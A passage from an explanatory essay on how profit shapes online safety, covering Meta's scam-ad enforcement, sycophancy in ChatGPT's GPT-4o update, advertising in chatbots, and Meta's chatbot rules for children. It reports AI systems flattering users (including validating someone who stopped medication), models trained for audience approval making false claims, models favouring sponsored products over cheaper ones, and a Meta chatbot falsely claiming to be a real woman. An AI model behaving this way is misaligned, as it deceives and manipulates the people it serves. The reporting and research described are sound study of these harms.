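The figure for early 2025 is the best evidence of a trade-off, because Meta itself partly attributed it to its effort to reduce mistakes. The later figures are about three times the one from before the change, but Meta altered its measurements in between, so we can't attribute the whole increase to the threshold. SMEX also objected that Meta had changed its rules on matters such as hate speech at the same time. A post that no longer breaks a rule no longer counts towards the prevalence figures, even if it hurts people as much as before.

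Better software can sometimes reduce both kinds of mistake. Nudity and sexual activity on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11% at the end of 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in mid-2026, which Meta credited to language models. But software can also fail unexpectedly. In late 2025, a bug more than doubled false positives for a short time, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026).

It is unclear whether the 2025 change was good for the public overall, because it benefited people whose harmless posts stayed up but harmed those who saw more bullying. Meta decided to keep automatically hiding bullying from teenagers, so it evidently thought the right threshold depended on who would see a post. It is also hard to tell whether profit was the reason for the change, since looser moderation can please users and politicians but put off advertisers.

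### Meta's scam ads

Meta's decisions about fraudulent advertisers are much easier to link to money, because its staff wrote down what better enforcement would cost. In November and December 2025, Reuters published a series by Horwitz, partly co-written with Engen Tham, based on internal Meta documents from the previous four years.

In late 2024 Meta projected that about 10% of that year's revenue, or $16 billion, would come from ads for scams and banned goods. It estimated that it showed people 15 billion "higher risk" scam ads a day, ads with clear signs of fraud, and earned about $7 billion a year from them. Its safety staff later estimated that its platforms were involved in a third of all successful scams in the United States.

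Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, said the documents gave a selective and distorted view. He called the 10.1% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate ads, but would not give Reuters a corrected figure. Meta later suggested that "real scams" might have made up 3–4% of its revenue in 2024, according to The Media Leader. This is $5 billion to $7 billion, not far from the documents' figure for higher-risk scam ads. The 10.1% estimate also included illegal gambling and banned products, so the two percentages may be consistent.

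#### Banning at 95% certainty

Meta banned an advertiser only if its software estimated at least a 95% chance that the advertiser was a fraudster. By the threshold rule, this cutoff makes sense only if wrongly banning an honest advertiser is 19 times as bad as missing a fraudster. If 100 advertisers each had a 90% chance of being fraudulent, Meta would keep about 90 fraudsters to protect about 10 honest businesses.

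One wrongful ban probably does less damage than 19 missed fraudsters. There is still reason to be careful about bans, because a florist banned the week before Mother's Day may lose a large part of the year's income. But the florist can appeal, and a fraudster can take the savings of many families.

The figure of 19 depends on the rule's assumptions, and some of them don't hold here. If only 80% of the advertisers that the software scored at 95% were fraudulent, the implied ratio would be 4. Meta also had a third option, charging suspected fraudsters more. If this prevented half of the harm from a fraudster and cost an honest advertiser a tenth as much as a ban, a 95% threshold for moving from the higher price to a ban would imply a ratio of about 11, which is still high but much less extreme.

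The calculation also leaves out the revenue Meta would lose by banning an advertiser. Suppose that a fraudster pays Meta $1,000 a month, takes $5,000 from victims, and costs Meta an average of $500 in fines and lost users. A company that counted only its own money wouldn't ban this fraudster even if it were certain of the fraud. Meta did ban some advertisers, so its policy was better than that, but a company that counts only its own losses can end up with a threshold near 100% without placing an especially high value on honest advertisers.

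Meta was also more lenient with advertisers that spent more. A small advertiser could collect at least eight flags for financial fraud before Meta blocked it, while some "High Value Accounts" could collect more than 500 strikes. A wrongful ban costs a big advertiser more than a small one, but a big fraudster also harms more people. If both harms grow at the same rate with an advertiser's size, the threshold should be the same for all advertisers. The leniency makes more sense as a way to protect Meta's revenue.

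Meta's rules also determined what counted as fraud. When Singapore's police sent the company 146 examples of scams in 2024, staff found that only 23% broke its policies. The rest, which included promotions for fake concert tickets, broke "the spirit of the policy, but not the letter". No threshold would have caught these ads, because they fell outside Meta's definition of fraud.

#### Penalty bids

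Meta charged advertisers more to win an ad auction if they looked fraudulent but fell short of the 95% threshold. It called these higher charges "penalty bids". The aim was to make fraud less profitable and show fewer scam ads.

Suppose a scammer wins 1,000 auctions at 1 cent each, so Meta earns $10. With a penalty, the scammer might win 600 auctions at 1.5 cents each, and Meta would earn $9. Users would see 40% fewer of the scammer's ads, while Meta would lose only 10% of its income from them. The documents describe the same trade-off, in which Meta sells fewer scam ads but makes more from each one.

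Stone said that in tests in the months after Meta introduced the penalties, scam reports fell and advertising revenue dropped slightly. If so, the policy was a partial fix that reduced some harm at some cost to Meta. But it also gave Meta a financial interest in advertisers it already suspected, and it was least effective against the most profitable scams, because a fake shop that never sends its goods can afford to pay more for an ad than a real shop can.

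Beijing Tengze Technology was one of Meta's 200 largest advertisers, comparable to BMW and Chanel. In 2024, Meta found that more than half of the company's ads broke the rules against deceptive practices, and responded by charging it more. Meta told Reuters that it later cut ties with the company but did not say when. A reporter who went to find the company's listed headquarters found a residential street in a mountain town, where the listed address did not exist.

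#### The limit on lost revenue

In the first half of 2025, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers could not take any action that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its total revenue, or about $135 million out of $90 billion. "We have specific revenue guardrails," the manager in charge wrote. The limit included revenue lost by blocking honest ads by mistake.

According to a November 2024 document, Meta made $3.5 billion every six months from just the scam ads with the highest legal risk, such as those that impersonated a famous person or brand. The limit was less than 4% of that.

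The comparison is a little unfair to Meta, because when the company blocks an ad, another takes its place. If the replacement paid 80% as much, Meta could remove $675 million of scam ads and lose $135 million. But $675 million is only about a fifth of the $3.5 billion. Stone said that the 0.15% came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit. Even if that is true, the manager told the team to be cautious because of it, so it could have affected their decisions.

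Meta expected fines of up to $1 billion for scam ads. According to the November 2024 document, income from the legally riskiest ads exceeded "the cost of any regulatory settlement involving scam ads". The document also recorded that the company's leaders had decided to act only when regulators were about to force them, rather than voluntarily vet advertisers more thoroughly. Stone denied that this was Meta's policy. The document's reasoning closely resembles that of the profit-maximising company in the spending model, which prevents harm only to the extent that it would have to pay for that harm.

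In October 2024, executives presented Zuckerberg with what they called a moderate approach, focused on countries where regulators seemed likely to act soon. They later settled on reducing the share of revenue from scams, illegal gambling and banned goods from 10.1% in 2024 to 7.3% by the end of 2025, 6% by the end of 2026 and 5.8% in 2027. Even if Meta's revenue stayed at its 2024 level of $164.5 billion, 5.8% of it would be about $9.5 billion a year. These targets were a real reduction, but they almost levelled off after 2026, well above zero. A company has good reasons not to aim for zero, since catching the last few fraudsters would mean banning many honest businesses. But the documents contain at least as much discussion of the revenue at stake as of the honest businesses.

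#### The China team

The strongest evidence that Meta could have done much better comes from its business in China. The Chinese government blocks Facebook and Instagram but lets Chinese companies advertise on them to people abroad. These ads brought Meta $18.4 billion in 2024, and the company calculated that about 19% of that came from ads for scams, illegal gambling, pornography and other banned content. Most of the fraud came from smaller businesses that bought ads through agencies, not from the large retailers Shein and Temu, Meta's biggest advertisers.

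Meta created a team that cut banned ads from 19% to 9% of its revenue from China in the second half of 2024. Meta then asked the team to pause its work "as a result of Integrity Strategy pivot and follow-up from Zuck", according to one document. The company disbanded the team, let new Chinese agencies onto its platforms again and shelved other measures that had worked in tests. By the middle of 2025, banned ads had risen back to about 16% of revenue from China. At the 2024 level of sales, the difference between 9% and 16% is worth about $1.3 billion a year.

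Stone said that the team was always temporary and that Zuckerberg had not ordered Meta to disband it but had told staff to redouble their efforts against scams everywhere, including in China. *Former Meta integrity chief says new report reveals ‘disappointing’ ad fraud epidemic* (Lazarus, 2025) also reports Stone's claim that Meta's teams had doubled their goal for reducing fraud. Concentrating on the worst scams worldwide could be a sensible use of staff, but it doesn't explain why Meta dropped measures that were working, or why it decided in February 2025 to stop trying to bring Chinese ads up to the standard of ads from elsewhere.

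These events don't isolate the effect of the team's departure, because scammers might have found ways around its methods even if it had stayed, and the new agencies made matters worse at the same time. Half of the $240 million a year in advertising from newly approved agencies broke Meta's rules, and the company stopped approving more of them in late 2024. But Meta had halved the problem within a few months using much the same technology, so the rate of banned ads in early 2024 was far above the lowest it could achieve.

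According to the documents, some of the ads were also hard to remove because Meta gave its main Chinese agencies a protection called "mistake prevention". When Meta's software flagged one of their ads, the ad kept running until a person had checked it, which could take days or never happen. Meta often shut down other advertisers' flagged ads immediately. The protection reduced false positives for Meta's best customers but exposed the public to more false negatives.

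In May 2025 Meta's staff found 800 accounts that had run $28 million of banned ads in a month. More than 75% of that amount went through protected accounts. When one employee asked whether Meta would punish the agencies responsible, another replied that "the revenue impact is too high". The staff proposed closing accounts that ran $2.8 million of the ads, but first wanted to check that colleagues responsible for growth didn't object. Meta said these figures were not final and that it had removed many dozens of accounts.

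Rob Leathern, who used to run Meta's advertising integrity work, told Lazarus there were ways to lower the rates. If a partner's ads broke the rules too often, he said, "you can just fire your worst-performing customers".

#### Making scams harder to find

Meta's fix for scam ads in Japan was partly superficial. Regulators there looked for scams in the Ad Library, a public database of ads on Meta's platforms, and Meta feared that Japan would make it verify every advertiser's identity. Its staff worked out which keywords and celebrity names people were searching for, ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the scams they found. In the last week they found fewer than 100 scam ads, and none in the last four days. A Japanese legislator said that fraudulent ads were already decreasing, and Japan did not require verification.

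Stone said there was nothing misleading about this, because Meta had deleted the ads from its platforms as well as from the library. That is a fair point, since the deleted ads could no longer be used to cheat anyone. But the staff chose their searches to make scams "not findable" for regulators, investigators and journalists. If regulators could no longer find any scam ads while many were still running, the visible cases fell by a larger share than the harm did. Meta's staff later compiled lists of likely searches for other countries too.

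Verifying advertisers would have done more, but it would also have cost more. Meta estimated that verifying them everywhere would cost about $2 billion, and that blocking those who did not pass could lose it up to 4.8% of its revenue, or about $7.9 billion a year based on 2024 revenue. Verification also reduces honest advertisers' privacy, because they must hand over identity documents and may have to let users see their name and location. But an honest advertiser who is wrongly suspected can prove their identity and keep advertising, so asking them for identification does much less harm than banning them.

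Taiwan made verification compulsory and threatened to fine Meta $180,000 for every unverified scam ad. Meta's staff calculated that the fines would exceed its profit there, and the company complied. In Meta's own tests, verification immediately reduced scam ads by as much as 29% in the markets that required it. Taiwan's government reported much larger falls over a year, 96% for investment scams and 94% for impersonation, but it had also introduced several other measures, including its own software for scanning ads.

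Globally, the fix was only partial. When Meta blocked an advertiser in Taiwan, its software showed the same ads more often in other countries, and Meta recovered much of the revenue. "This would go for harm as well," according to one document. The software was filling advertising space as usual, but protecting people in Taiwan exposed people elsewhere to more harm.

#### Why Google did better

An internal Meta review in April 2025 concluded that "it is easier to advertise scams on Meta platforms than Google". Staff based this on fraudsters' discussions of their work in online communities. Consultants Meta hired to study its Chinese business similarly reported that Google required thorough identity checks and that TikTok was stricter than Meta. Google began phasing in verification for all advertisers in 2020, and by 2025 it had verified more than 90% of them. Verified advertisers brought in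 only 55% of Meta's advertising revenue in 2024.

Published figures are less useful for comparing the companies. According to Platformer's *Meta has a scam problem*, Google removed 415 million scam ads in 2024, while Meta removed 134 million in most of 2025. But Google sells more ads, and a company may remove more scams because it has more of them. No platform publishes the share of its ads that are scams.

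Google, one of Gebru's own examples, is also a for-profit company. If it does keep out more scammers than Meta, a profit goal can't fully explain Meta's results. The internal review gave no reason for the difference. Google might lose more when people stop trusting its ads, or its managers might have looked further ahead. Leathern told Lazarus that scams eventually make advertising less effective for all advertisers. A company could therefore maximise profit by being stricter than Meta was, and Meta may have made a mistake even by its own standards.

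Stone cited a 58% fall in user reports of scam ads over 18 months as evidence of Meta's progress. This is encouraging, but Platformer questioned how much to celebrate a fall in reports when Meta was failing to act on so many valid ones. Reports may also fall because people stop making them once they learn that nothing happens.

### Lawsuits and regulators in 2026

Meta has since promised to verify many more advertisers, a big change from the approach its documents had described as "reactive only". Verified advertisers brought in 70% of its ad revenue by early 2026, and Meta (2026) set a goal of raising that to 90% by the end of the year. The rest would come from low-risk businesses, "like your local ice cream shop".

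The goal may be less strict than it looks. Meta planned to earn 6% of its revenue from scams and other banned ads at the end of 2026, and all of that could in principle fall within the 10% from unverified advertisers. Whether it does will depend on how well Meta identifies the low-risk businesses, so the share of scam ads would be a better target than the share of verified revenue.

Meta also took down more than 159 million scam ads in 2025, 92% of them before anyone had reported them. It later acted against 3.7 million scammers' accounts with help from Singapore's police, according to Digital Journal's *Meta acts against 3.7 mn scammers' accounts with Singapore police help* (2026). But these figures don't measure how many scams Meta missed.

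In the United States, several groups are trying to make Meta pay for the harm. *Meta sued over crypto fraud* (Kitson, 2026) reports that three people who say they fell for cryptocurrency scams filed a class action alleging that Meta actively helped to create, place and target the ads. In an earlier test for Reuters, Horwitz bought ads promising a weekly return of 10%, and Meta's AI offered to improve them with lines such as "Tired of living paycheck to paycheck?" His ads reached more than 20,000 people, but Meta's system blocked them in Taiwan and Singapore, where verification is compulsory.

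Such cases are hard to win. MediaPost's *Consumer Federation Battles Meta Over Scam Ads* (2026) reports that the Consumer Federation of America is disputing Meta's claim to immunity under Section 230, an American law that generally protects websites from liability for what other people publish on them. Law360's *Meta Nears Ax Of Suits Over Pump-And-Dump Facebook Ads* reports that a federal judge called Meta's arguments for dismissal "very compelling" in another case, about ads that impersonated financial professionals.

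On 3 December 2026 the European Commission announced a preliminary finding that Meta had broken the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, by failing to protect users from scam ads. According to the Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), the risk had stayed largely unchanged through Meta's first four annual risk assessments. The Commission also found that Meta had not put measures in place to detect fake accounts that posted scam ads in bulk. Meta "firmly" rejected the findings, according to an Associated Press report cited in Bot Mutiny's *EU Says Meta Failed to Stop Scam Ads on Facebook, Instagram* (2026). It can still reply before the Commission decides.

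The maximum fine is 6% of worldwide annual turnover, or about $9.9 billion based on Meta's 2024 revenue. That is more than the company was earning in a year from higher-risk scam ads and almost ten times the penalties it had expected. Any fine actually imposed could be far smaller.

Meta has used a version of the argument from scale in its defence. In September it told an American court that its terms of service do not promise "the impossible task" of keeping every user from ever seeing misleading content, MediaPost's *Meta Pushes Court To Toss Scam Ads Suit* (2026) reports. Facebook users had already argued in an appeal that Meta had the capacity to keep scammers off, according to MediaPost's *Facebook Users To Court* (2026). Meta is right that nobody could stop every scam, but the Commission is asking for measures such as better training for reviewers, easier reporting and advertiser verification.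 Meta's own documents indicate that it could introduce verification in any country where it operates in less than six weeks.

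## When chatbots are tuned to keep users coming back

Meta's managers decided how much revenue they would give up to stop scam ads, but a chatbot can come to serve its maker's income without anyone making such a decision. The company only has to train the model on what users like, or release whichever version brings the most people back. Many users like to hear that they are right, so the chatbot can end up flattering them and agreeing with them too much, which researchers call "sycophancy".

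### How approval turns into flattery

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company updates ChatGPT. Engineers first train a model on ideal answers from people and other models, then train it further to write answers that score highly. The score combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The weight of each signal affects how the model behaves.

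Suppose that someone who has insulted a friend asks whether to apologise. An honest answer scores 0.8 on the company's main signal, and 50% of users give it a thumbs-up. A flattering answer scores only 0.6, but 90% of users give it a thumbs-up. If the total score is

main signal + *w* × share of thumbs-up

then the honest answer wins only if *w* is below 0.5. With a higher *w*, training makes the model more flattering, even though nobody at the company wanted a flatterer.

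A release test can have the same effect. In an A/B test, a company gives different versions of a product to different groups of users and compares the results. Suppose engineers build ten versions of a chatbot that happen to differ in how much they praise people. If users return more often to the versions that praise them more, and the company releases the version with the highest return rate, it will probably release one that flatters users. This could happen even if user ratings played no part in training.

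A company has good commercial reasons to count return visits, because a chatbot that people abandon earns nothing. But the count doesn't distinguish between someone who comes back because ChatGPT fixed their spreadsheet and someone who comes back because it praised their poetry.

### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collects some of the answers that users reported. When one user claimed to have stopped taking medication and to be hearing radio signals through the walls, ChatGPT replied that it was proud of them for speaking their truth. Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day.

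OpenAI published two explanations. In the shorter one, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and too little to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. In the longer one, published on 2 May, it said the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to the chatbot's memory and to how fresh its data was. Each change had looked useful on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

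OpenAI said it released the update because its standard tests looked good and the small group of users in the A/B test liked the new version. Some expert testers had said that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI went with the users' reactions, a decision it later described as "the wrong call". It had no release test for sycophancy, although it had already published principles against sycophancy in its models.

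OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before releases and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch even when the A/B test results were good. It also promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, which would address the cause of the flattery if the company could measure that satisfaction. But three months later Georgetown Law noted that OpenAI had published no technical details of its fixes and had not arranged an independent check of them.

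OpenAI did not mention revenue in either of its accounts. Haste may also have contributed. According to Georgetown Law, the Financial Times had reported that month that OpenAI had substantially cut the time and resources it spent on safety testing.

### What employees told The New York Times

The newspaper article *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. It reports that by April 2025, the share of users who returned each day or week had become an important measure at the company. OpenAI had narrowed many candidate updates to the handful that scored best for intelligence and safety. Four employees said that in an A/B test, users preferred the answers of a version called HH and were more likely to return to it daily.

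The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH was too eager to prolong conversations and praised people extravagantly. Employees set up an internal messaging channel to discuss the problem, but OpenAI released HH anyway.

In its own account, OpenAI says only that users liked the new version, while the employees say that users also returned more often. Hannah Wong, a spokeswoman, said the company watches return visits because they show that ChatGPT "is useful enough to come back to". That is reasonable up to a point, and HH had already done well on other tests, so return visits were not OpenAI's only concern. But return visits seem to have helped HH win, against the judgement of the people whose job was to notice this kind of fault.

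OpenAI said that the version it restored gave "more balanced" answers. The reporters write that this version, called GG, dated from late March and was among "the last couple of" updates that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had described as too sycophantic. They say OpenAI kept GG because going back further would have lost improvements in maths, science and coding. The rollback was therefore at best a partial fix, since it replaced the version that people were mocking online with one that had a milder form of the same fault.

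Even so, OpenAI had withdrawn HH, a version that increased daily use in its own tests. A company that cared only about daily use would have kept it. OpenAI's managers may have worried about its reputation or been sincerely alarmed. We can't tell which from this episode, because a profit-maximising company that planned a year ahead would also have withdrawn a chatbot that was making it look ridiculous.

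OpenAI was much slower to deal with harm in private conversations. In March, Altman had started receiving emails from people who believed ChatGPT was revealing the mysteries of the universe to them. At the time, the company searched conversations for fraud and foreign influence campaigns but not for signs of psychological distress. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. Some of these people might have become ill anyway, and the cases don't show how common the problem is. But users had posted HH's silliest answers within hours, so the difference in speed fits the argument that companies deal first with the harms outsiders can see.

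A month-long study by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology recruited 981 people to use ChatGPT every day. Those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This doesn't prove that heavy use harmed them, because unhappy people may talk to chatbots more. Either way, time spent with ChatGPT is a poor measure of how well it serves people.

### A safer model and a new target

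In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o as the default with GPT-5, which agreed with users less and pushed back against delusions. Psychiatrists at Stanford, working with the children's media charity Common Sense Media, found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at recognising mental health problems, though it still missed harmful patterns that developed over long conversations. The April release is hard to blame on the limits of the technology, because OpenAI was able to make a less sycophantic chatbot within months and could have tested for sycophancy earlier, as its competitor Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022.

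Some users found GPT-5 cold. In October, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure ever. According to four employees, he said that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. A memo linked to his message set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. OpenAI also let customers choose a personality for ChatGPT, such as "candid" or "friendly".

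The goal pressured staff to raise the same number on which HH had done better. That doesn't prove OpenAI made ChatGPT more flattering again, because a faster or more accurate chatbot would also attract users. The company also had reason to be careful by then, since it faced five lawsuits over users' deaths.

OpenAI has been willing to disappoint some of its most devoted users. It brought GPT-4o back once after protests, but then decided to retire it on 13 February 2026 despite further protests, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported for Fortune. By then only 0.1% of ChatGPT's users still used GPT-4o daily, so the decision probably cost the company little.

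### Why flattery sells

Experiments confirm that people like sycophantic chatbots, even when the flattery makes them behave worse. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) first compared 11 models with people and found that the models endorsed what users had done 49% more often on average. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. Other Reddit users had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them 51% of the time.

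The Decoder describes a case in which someone hung their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The most popular human answer was that visitors to parks without bins are expected to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable" and the lack of bins unfortunate.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the most realistic one, 800 people recalled a real quarrel and discussed it with a chatbot for eight turns. The researchers had set up the chatbot either to endorse or to disapprove of what the person had done.

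| After talking to the flattering chatbot, people | Difference from the other group |
|---|---|
| thought they had been in the right | 25% more |
| were willing to repair the relationship | 10% less |
| expected to use the chatbot again for similar questions | 13% more |

Participants across the experiments also wrote letters to the other person in the quarrel. Of those who had received disapproving advice, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received flattering advice. People trusted the advice less if they thought it came from AI rather than a human, but this belief made no difference to how they judged the quarrel.

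Some of the difference in these results may come from the effect of criticism, because nobody received neutral advice. It was left out because people in earlier tests often took neutral answers as approval. People also said they would return after having only one conversation, which is weaker evidence than a record of what they did over several months. The tests of the 11 models covered GPT-4o and others of its generation, not the newer models that have replaced them.

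The quarrels also show that flattery can harm people other than the user. A user who wrongly refuses to apologise may give a flattering chatbot a thumbs-up, but the friend who never gets an apology can't rate the response. Putting more weight on user satisfaction would make this externality worse.

Still, a chatbot can learn to flatter users even if the company that makes it has no revenue target. In a 2023 Anthropic study of 266 common misconceptions, described by Georgetown Law, models trained to predict people's preferences often rated a convincing answer that agreed with the user above an accurate one that contradicted the user. Profit better explains why a company would keep relying on those ratings once it knew about the problem.

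### Competing for sales, votes and attention

A chatbot trained to win customers may learn to deceive them. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested this with two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. The models wrote sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for politicians and social media posts about the news. For each task, an audience of 20 people with different personalities, all simulated by GPT-4o mini, chose between two messages. El and Zou then trained the models to write messages more like the winning ones. In the version shown below, the models also learned to predict the reasons the audience gave for its choices.

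The table shows how far a trained model's win rate against its untrained version exceeded 50%, and the share of messages that another model, GPT-4o, flagged as misrepresenting the product or spreading disinformation.

| Task and model | Extra wins, in percentage points | Flagged before training | Flagged after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 0.5 | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 5.9 | 2.3% | 2.6% |
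| Elections, Qwen | 3.0 | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 4.9 | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 7.5 | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 2.4 | 7.8% | 5.5% |

The false claims were often small. One sales pitch described a watch case as silicone, although the product description did not mention the material. One post about a bombing in Pakistan that killed at least 78 people gave the death toll as 80. El and Zou had told the models to stay truthful, but the training rewarded them only for winning.

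Deception rose in five of the six cases, but most of the increases were small. Qwen's deceptive sales pitches rose from roughly 9 to 13 in every 1,024, and its pitches hardly sold any better. Llama's posts became both more popular and more accurate, so winning attention does not always require more falsehood. The 6.3% gain in sales and 14% rise in deceptive marketing that the paper's summary pairs together come from two different training methods. The method that produced the 6.3% gain increased deception by 5.7%.

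El and Zou checked one result with real people, who preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56%, almost exactly the rate predicted using the simulated audience. But no sensible company would train a model on sales alone. A company could also penalise false claims in the training score, and whether it did would depend partly on how much those claims cost it.

### Advertising in chatbots

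OpenAI announced in February 2026 that it was testing ads in ChatGPT, according to the references in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026). Advertising gives a chatbot's owner a reason to influence what users buy as well as how long they stay.

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, asked 23 models to help people book flights. They told each model that the company earned commission from certain airlines, and encouraged but did not require it to favour them. The model then had to recommend either a cheap flight or a sponsored one that cost nearly twice as much. Eighteen of the 23 recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time.

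Grok 4.1 Fast recommended the sponsored flight 83% of the time, compared with 50% for GPT-5.1, 37% for Gemini 3 Pro and 28% for Claude 4.5 Opus. On average, the models recommended it to 64% of customers who seemed well off and 49% of those who seemed poor. In another test, GPT-5.1 recommended a predatory lender's sponsored loan 71% of the time.

Wu and colleagues' results show that many models will put a sponsor ahead of a customer at a mere suggestion, and that a developer can train a model to resist more often. They don't show how any company's real ads work, because the researchers wrote the instructions themselves. Users can also protect themselves. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated the test on twelve models and added short requests from the user. The best of these reduced sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 across ten open models, and to zero in two OpenAI models. But most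 people don't suspect a bias, so they wouldn't think to make such a request.

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tested this on 2,012 people who regularly read e-books. Each participant chose a book to keep from a real catalogue. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, and they used five leading models in turn as the shopping assistant.

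| How people shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Correctly identified what was promoted |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first but described neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

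The last column is an average score that counts anyone who noticed no bias as zero. Putting the sponsored books first made little difference, but persuasion by the chatbot made a very large one. The drop from adding labels was small enough to be chance. If a regulator required labels but still let the chatbot argue for the sponsor, the fix would be superficial.

The experiment provides less evidence about how much people lost. The sponsored books were chosen at random, so they were probably as good as the others. When the researchers offered $1 in place of the book, people who had been persuaded kept their choice about as often as everyone else. After they learned which books were sponsored, the share keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points. People would lose more if sponsors sold worse products or charged more, as in the flight experiment.

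#### Ads and subscriptions

A company that sells subscriptions has less reason to keep people talking than one that sells ads. Suppose each hour of use costs 10 cents in computing and a free user brings in 30 cents an hour from ads. If that user's time goes from 20 hours a month to 40, the company's monthly profit from them doubles from $4 to $8. A subscriber pays $20 a month regardless, so the same increase lowers the profit from $18 to $16.

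The company could still gain if heavy users were more likely to renew. If 80% of subscribers who use the chatbot for 20 hours a month renew, the expected profit per subscriber for the following month is 0.8 × $18, or $14.40. At 40 hours, more than 90% would have to renew for the company to do better. So a subscription business wants its users to like the chatbot but doesn't necessarily want them to use it more. The business can still profit from flattery, which may make people renew without making them talk for longer.

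Subscriptions have not been enough to keep ads out of chatbots. Salvi and colleagues note that companies previously called advertising in chat a "last resort", and attribute the change to the high cost of training and running the models and to usage growing faster than revenue.

### Meta's rules for chatbots and children

Meta staff approved, in writing, chatbot behaviour much worse than the flattery that can arise from training. On 14 August 2025, Horwitz reported for Reuters on an internal document of more than 200 pages, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", which defined acceptable chatbot behaviour for Meta's staff and contractors. One rule allowed a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual", though another banned describing children under 13 as sexually desirable. The document also allowed false medical advice, on the grounds that no policy required information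 to be accurate. According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved it.

Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed the passages about flirting and romantic role play with children after Reuters asked about them. Stone, Meta's spokesman, said that the examples were "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies" and should never have been allowed. He admitted that the company had enforced its ban on such conversations inconsistently. US senator Hawley complained in *Hawley Letter to Meta re AI Chatbots Engaging Romantically with Kids* (2025) that Meta had retracted the rules only once they "came to light", and told the company to preserve its records for Congress.

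Some evidence suggests that the wish to keep people chatting influenced these rules. Current and former employees who had worked on the chatbots told Horwitz that the rules reflected Meta's emphasis on engagement. Two of them said Zuckerberg had scolded managers for being too cautious about digital companions and complained that safety restrictions had made the chatbots boring. Meta did not comment on this. The employees' account doesn't show that Zuckerberg knew about the rule on children, and a company that thought carefully about its profits would hardly have risked the scandal. But Meta can't use its scale as an excuse, as companies usually do, because it could have banned romantic conversations with children by writing a different sentence.

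Horwitz also reported on Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old man in New Jersey whose mind had been failing since a stroke. A Meta chatbot called "Big sis Billie" flirted with him, repeatedly told him it was a real woman and gave him an address in New York. In March 2025 he set out to meet her, fell in the dark on the way to the train and died three days later. Meta declined to comment on his death.

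Meta later blocked its chatbots from having romantic conversations with teenagers or discussing self-harm with them (The Decoder, 2025). This went further than deleting a passage from a rulebook, because it was meant to change what the chatbots do. But when Reuters published its reports, Meta's rules still let chatbots flirt with adults and give them false information, and did not restrict chatbots from claiming to be real people, so the deletions would not have protected Wongbandue.

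## Product safety law and the comparison with cars

Meta removed its rules on flirting with children only after a journalist asked about them. Gebru thought companies like this would change only if forced to, and gave car law as an example. In the Bloomberg Businessweek interview, she imagined a carmaker saying it can't guarantee that every car is safe because it sells millions of them. She also imagined one that gives customers nowhere to complain, even if a car "spontaneously combusts", because it sells all over the world. No regulator would accept these excuses. Gebru added that carmakers have to spend proportionately more on safety than technology companies do, though she gave no figures.

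### What car law requires

Under the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966, the American government sets minimum standards for things like brakes and seat belts, and carmakers certify that their own cars meet them. A maker that finds a safety defect must tell the regulator within five working days, notify owners and repair the fault free of charge. American law doesn't require makers to guarantee that their cars will never hurt anyone. Tens of thousands of people still die on American roads every year, and the carmaker usually isn't to blame.

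In 1968 General Motors argued that it had no duty to design cars for collisions, because crashing is not an intended use of a car. A federal appeals court disagreed, reasoning that crashes are foreseeable and a maker can take reasonable care to reduce the injuries. In 1975 another court considered General Motors pickup trucks whose wheels kept breaking, partly because owners had overloaded them. It held that a vehicle has a defect if a significant number fail in normal use, and that normal use includes the kinds of abuse a maker should expect. A social media company is in a similar position if it didn't write a hateful post but could easily have predicted it.

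Reasonable care has a rough formula, which Judge Learned Hand proposed in a 1947 case about a runaway barge. Someone is careless if they skip a precaution when

cost of the precaution < reduction in the probability of harm × size of the harm

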